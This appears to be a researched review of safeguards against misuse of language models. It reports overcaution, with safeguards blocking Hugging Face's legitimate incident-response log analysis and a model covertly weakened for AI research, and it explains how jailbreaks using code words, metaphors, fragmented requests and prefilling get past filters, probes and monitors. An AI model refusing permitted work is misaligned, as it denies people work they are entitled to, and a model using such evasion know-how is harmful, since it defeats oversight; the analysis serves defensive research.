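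Training that judges answers should be less sensitive to the user's wording, because a dangerous procedure has much the same steps whatever the user calls it. The scoring model can detect those steps during training even if the prompt looks innocent, and the trained model learns not to write them. The method therefore acts on both r and q, the chance that an answer is useful for harm. In these tests it reduced over-refusal.

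The benefit depends on the model detecting a dangerous answer as it writes it, because the scoring model is used only during training. Chua and colleagues found that requests disguised as code produced only moderate signs of harmfulness, even after the model had begun to answer. Yuan and colleagues split their results by intent and subject but not by how common the wording was, so the effect on rare expressions is still untested.

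### Unlearning

Refusal training, reasoning and safe completions all leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning, which mainly affects q, tries to remove or suppress that knowledge after pretraining, so that the model's answer is useless even if it complies.

Knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove can often be recovered. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering. This matters most for open models, which anyone can retrain. Users of a closed model can usually change only their prompts, so what matters there is whether unlearning holds when they reword or translate the subject.

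There is some encouraging evidence that two related methods help against simple rewording. Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it originally did. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations to provoke harmful replies, then trains the model not to give them. Wang and colleagues tested both on Llama-3-8B alongside their own method.

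| Version of Llama-3-8B | Past-tense requests | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 21% | 32% |
| Reasoning with guidelines | 6% | 26% |
| Circuit breaking | 2% | 4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2% | 2% |

Both held up better than reasoning did. But these figures count unsafe replies, so they don't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. The requests were also in English and used mostly common words.

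Unlearning may be less reliable when a model handles both text and images. Aerni and colleagues warn that unlearning only the written descriptions of a concept may leave a model able to draw it. The earlier finding that edits to written facts often failed to change generated pictures supports this warning.

Researchers could test rare expressions and translations fairly simply. They could make a model unlearn a harmless subject using plain English text, then ask it the same questions about that subject in plain English, with rare synonyms and in several other languages. If accuracy fell to chance only in plain English, the method would have blocked one way of reaching the knowledge without removing it. The test should also cover neighbouring subjects, because unlearning can damage the model's knowledge of them. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method partly because earlier studies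 had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A model can't reveal what it never learned, however the user phrases the request. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject to make a blocklist.
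2. Software searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few to need further review.
3. In the stronger version of the filter, the researchers removed all the remaining documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining collection. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training, so the researchers removed 5.0% of the documents there instead of 9.4%.

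Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the post-training methods withstood.

The questions tested a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. Even the unfiltered model answered only about 50% of them correctly, against 25% for guessing, so the experiment gives little evidence about removing deep expertise from a much larger model. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences resisted attackers who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

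Filtering acts on q and perhaps on u, and it depends on the wording of the training documents, not the wording of the prompt. A document that uses only rare names for a restricted subject may contain too few blocklist terms to be passed to the classifier.

The problem is probably worse for filters that judge images by their captions, which Aerni and colleagues warned about, because a short caption is more likely than a long document to avoid every listed term. A scientific article that uses an unusual name for one organism will probably still contain several other terms from the blocklist, but changing one word in a caption may be enough to get it past the filter.

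Such a filter could even widen the refusal gap. It would remove pages that use both the common and the rare name, because they contain a listed term, but keep pages that use only the rare name. The model would then learn about the subject under its rare name, with little to connect that name to the common one in its refusal examples.

Providers could check the images as well as the captions. For text, they could run the classifier on every document. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, classifying roughly 8% of the documents took about 0.8% of the training computation, so classifying all of them might have taken about 10%. The share would be much smaller for a leading model, because the computation needed to classify a document does not grow with the size of the model being trained.

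### Safety reflections during pretraining

Even a perfect filter may not be enough, because a model can derive harmful answers from harmless facts. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with invented drugs and their effects. Stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming the drug to someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

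The researchers trained small models on different versions of this data and attacked them by prefilling the start of the reply. When they removed only the harmful statements, the attack still succeeded 30.6% of the time, because the models could reverse the safe statements. Removing everything about dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

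Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short judgement into the training text after every segment of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the text ends after an unsafe segment. The model learns to judge its own writing this way and to stop after writing something unsafe. In the artificial world, this reduced the attack's success rate to 7.6% and kept accuracy at 75%.

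Li and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. The table shows how often prefilling produced an unsafe reply.

| Where the training included reflections | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training, and reflections in pretraining alone had no effect. General ability was nearly unchanged, at 46.8% with reflections in both stages and 47.6% without any. The model with reflections also showed no sign of increased over-refusal, giving helpful replies to 96% of harmless requests, compared with 94% for the model without them.

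The study also tested automatically optimised strings added to the prompt, and further training, but not rare expressions. Reflections could help with rare expressions because the model judges its own answer, which may be in plain language. Reflections affect r by stopping an answer partway through, and they affect q if the part the user has already received is too incomplete to be useful. One segment may still reveal a short dangerous fact.

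Like a blocklist, the labels can miss harmful passages that use rare expressions. The classifier that produced the labels has only 0.6 billion parameters and may not recognize such expressions. If it labels one of these passages "Safe", pretraining will teach the larger model the same mistake.

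## Trials of filters, monitoring and restricted access

A provider can also add safeguards around the model without changing it. Filters and monitoring mostly affect m, the chance that a restricted exchange goes undetected, while access rules limit who can send certain requests.

### Word lists and filters that read only the answer

The simplest filter blocks any prompt that contains a word on a list, so a rare synonym gets through until somebody adds it to the list.

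Approximate matching, which counts how many single-character changes turn one word into another, helps only with respellings. A filter that blocks any word within one change of "steal" would catch "stea1", with the digit one at the end, but it would also block "steel". To catch the synonym "pilfer", which is six changes away, the filter would have to block every word of up to six letters.

A classifier built from a language model can recognize many synonyms because of its pretraining, but it can still miss a restricted subject if it checks only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, or to answer in metaphors. Such an answer may make sense only when read with the prompt that set up the substitution. Other attackers scattered fragments of a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble,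 which got past a classifier that checked only the prompt.

A classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer can catch these attacks because the prompt explains the code. But if the user types a code word the model learned in pretraining and the model repeats it throughout its answer, neither text gives the classifier a definition of the unfamiliar word.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

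Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which use one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about permitted and restricted content. The version for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

1. A helpful-only model writes prompts and answers that cover both kinds of content.
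2. Language models paraphrase and translate these examples and combine them with known jailbreak methods.
3. The helpful-only model also devises new attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. Anthropic trains the prompt classifier on this material and on a pool of harmless prompts. It also trains the classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.
5. The answer classifier learns to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If its score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

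The second step adds rare synonyms and little-used languages to the training data, but only those the models happen to produce. The rule against coded communication covers only codes that users set up in the conversation.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six that were about as detailed as the unguarded model's. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak had benefited from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had fired.

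This early version refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

### The exchange classifier and the probe

The successor, from January 2026, began with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. A request scattered in fragments often becomes detectable during the answer, because the model starts to put the fragments together.

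The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the researchers could make the smaller classifier very sensitive.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. It multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system combines two scores:

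**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Suppose the main model has learned a rare term for a restricted subject but the separate classifier has not. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the system would stop the answer even though the classifier had missed the term.

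The probe is the most promising feature of the design for rare expressions, because it draws on what the main model has learned. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, so combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks.

But the probe is trained on labelled examples and may miss harm that is worded differently. The probes in *Minionese* fell close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu, and Chua and colleagues found only moderate signs of harm in answers to requests disguised as code. If the probe's score is too low, the exchange never reaches the separate classifier. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token can't stop an answer. This protects people who use an ordinary word that doubles as a code word,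 but it makes detection depend on the rest of the exchange.

### What the red-team counts establish

Cunningham and colleagues set eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The intervals in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Refusals on real traffic | Relative running cost |
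|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The intervals treat each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare independent events. If the expected number of vulnerabilities is λ, the chance of finding exactly k is:

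**P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!**

For the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities, the lower limit is 0.24, the λ at which the chance of finding two or more is 2.5%. The upper limit is 7.22, the λ at which the chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 2.26 converts them to rates per 100,000 queries. The same method gives limits on λ of 6.9 and 22.2 for the older design's 13 vulnerabilities.

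The two intervals overlap almost completely. The older design's observed rate was 2.1 times as high, but the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.5 to 19. If the two designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. The figure is about 15% even when the final version is compared with the older design.

The real uncertainty is larger, because red-teamers often send many variants of one idea, so their queries are not independent. The tests also used different models. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage version guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions before the last two tests. The researchers doubt that the change of model affected the first comparison much, since earlier work found that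 robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The best argument for the exchange classifier is still its ability to interpret answers that make no sense without the prompt, rather than its lower count.

In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming the final version, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail. Nobody in the bounty programme had found a fully universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did. According to a footnote in the paper, they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result for the final version is therefore weak evidence about whether such experts could jailbreak it.

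Most of the fall in refusals did not come from the new architecture. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

At a rate of 0.05%, a system flags 500 of every million requests. If ten of those million requests were harmful and the system caught them all, 98% of its flags would still be false. Chemists would get more of these false flags than most people, because they ask far more questions near the line between harmless and harmful. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

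### Whether the tests covered code words from pretraining

Neither paper reports a separate test of code words that the model learned in pretraining. The red-teamers could choose their own wording, so some may have tried such words. But Anthropic paid them for universal jailbreaks, and in the last two tests it paid less for attacks that got fewer questions answered. A tester who knew a synonym for one chemical therefore had little reason to spend time on it.

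Cunningham and colleagues discuss coded language whose meaning is given in the prompt. Their results therefore suggest that exchange classifiers help against codes that users invent in the chat, but don't show how well these classifiers detect a term that nobody explains.

### Rewriting prompts into plain language

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tested a guardrail that translates an unusual prompt into ordinary wording before judging it.

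1. A language model rewrites the prompt, including any images, as a plain English instruction without answering it.
2. The guarded model responds to the rewritten instruction.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it.
4. Otherwise, the guarded model answers the original prompt.

Tests of the guardrail on GPT-4o used two kinds of attack that hid the request in images. The guardrail reduced the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, an existing Nvidia product, did about as well on attacks (7%) but refused 42% of harmless prompts. The tests did not include rare synonyms or code words. The guardrail's rewriting also adds at least one extra response to every request.

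If the rewriter can't interpret a term, it may copy the term unchanged. The guarded model then evaluates the same wording that its refusal training failed to cover, so the guardrail has no effect. The rewriter may instead replace the term with something harmless. The guarded model then accepts the rewritten version but, in the fourth step, answers the original prompt, which it may interpret correctly. Answering the rewritten version would avoid this second failure, but honest users would get wrong answers whenever the rewriter misinterpreted their prompts.

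Broomfield and colleagues recommend using a rewriter at least as capable as the guarded model, and used GPT-4o for both. This reduces the risk that only the guarded model can interpret a rare term. The rewriter may still leave the term in place, because a rare synonym already looks like plain English. A rewriter with modal aphasia might also be unable to put the term's meaning into words.

The model refuses the invented "uncommon" term from the theory section 40% of the time, so it answers 60% of the requests it understands. Suppose the rewriter substitutes the common word in 70% of cases and copies the rare term in the other 30%. The model refuses the common word 98% of the time, so the guardrail would cut the share of answered requests from 60% to about 19%. In nearly all the requests still answered, the rewriter would have copied the rare term.

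### Monitoring accounts over time

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges, while a filter checks one at a time. Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days, which supports this monitoring, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the retention policy harms the company's relations with customers.

Monitoring works best against projects that take many requests. If each request in a weapons project had an independent 5% chance of raising a flag, 60 requests would raise at least one about 95% of the time. A single request for a forbidden image would be flagged only 5% of the time. A code word can make detection unlikely even over a long project, because a filter that can't detect the word may miss all 60 requests. Monitoring would then catch the user only through other requests that use plainer wording.

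One flag is too little evidence to suspend an account. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, an honest user who sent 1,000 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1.4% chance of three or more. These figures assume false flags are spread evenly, but a toxicologist could easily collect three in an afternoon, so a person or a more capable model needs to review the conversations before the provider acts.

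Stored conversations are especially useful when a provider discovers a new code word. The provider can search the past month's traffic for the word, see which accounts used it, and look for other unfamiliar terms in those accounts' prompts.

### Patching after discovery

A provider that knows how a bypass works can retrain its filter to block it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such repair in unusual detail. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This finding led to the US government's order of 12 June.

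Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

The 99% figure applies to the technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it. It is easy to block a specific rare synonym, but the next synonym may have nothing in common with it that a filter could be trained to detect.

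Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may unlock only harmless material. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the early bypasses as proof that the restriction had failed. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or ambiguous cases beyond it, not the core capabilities it was trying to withhold.

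Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), to decide which reports need the fastest response. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find gets the lowest mark on this criterion, and one that is already public gets the highest. This criterion is hard to apply to code words, because a word may take outsiders months to decipher while every member of the group that uses it already knows it. A provider that judged by its own difficulty in finding the word would score it too low.

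### Verified access for sensitive work

Filters have trouble distinguishing a professional from an attacker who asks for the same thing. In the logs that Cisco Talos studied, attackers often succeeded by falsely claiming to have permission. Verified access replaces such claims with checks of the user's identity.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
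|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide business registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls, which make verified accounts harder to steal. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest tier. It generally requires participants to let it retain their data, and it still prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

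OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security project, had gained Blue and Red tiers and a model for approved users only. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, at first only to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

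In an example that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, an unverified user who asks for exploit code gets a message that the system has flagged the chat. The message points to the verification scheme and suggests rephrasing the request if the flag seems wrong. This helps an honest user who worded a question badly, but someone trying different wordings to find one that works also learns that the last one failed.

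Giving verified professionals separate access lets a provider filter everyone else's requests more broadly. It doesn't make the filter better at recognising rare expressions, and a sufficiently obscure term may get past even a broad filter. Verified access helps little where no ordinary profession needs the output, as with images of child sexual abuse.

### The cost to legitimate users

Broad filters can make a model unusable for some professional work. Anthropic expected Fable 5's biology filter to interrupt far fewer questions about symptoms or laboratory results after the August update. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and the company said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to other Claude models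 with looser biology safeguards.

Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had also covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, but withdrew the policy a day after launch. A hidden limit is worse for honest users than one they know about. They can respond to a known restriction, but with a hidden one they may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can produce.

The most prominent complaint came from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models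 as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

The safeguards blocked Hugging Face, which had a harmless purpose, because its material was full of plainly dangerous text. A rare expression or code word can cause the opposite failure, letting a harmful request through because the prompt looks innocent. Making a filter more sensitive to dangerous-looking text would block more defenders without catching the code word.

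Cisco Talos calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty" and argues that it favours attackers, who can use unrestricted models. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and to consider sending refused prompts to their own unrestricted model. SiliconANGLE reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued more broadly that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

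That argument is strong for log analysis, which an open model did, but much weaker for tasks that only the most capable closed models can do. Anthropic draws a similar distinction for finding vulnerabilities. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find at least some of those they can.

Anthropic does not defend blocking work like Hugging Face's. It lists log analysis and incident response as benign in its published rules for Fable 5, and says that any blocks on such work are probably false positives caused by the safety margin. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly respond to the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists investigating suspicious activity among the uses of Daybreak, and Anthropic's Defense Access tier explicitly covers incident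 response, but Anthropic warns that verified users may still have permitted work blocked.

Defenders also have to be verified before an emergency. The intruder spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend, so a defender who applied after detecting such an attack could still be waiting for approval during most of it, even if Anthropic met its two-day target. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves, which also keeps stolen credentials and other sensitive data on their own systems.
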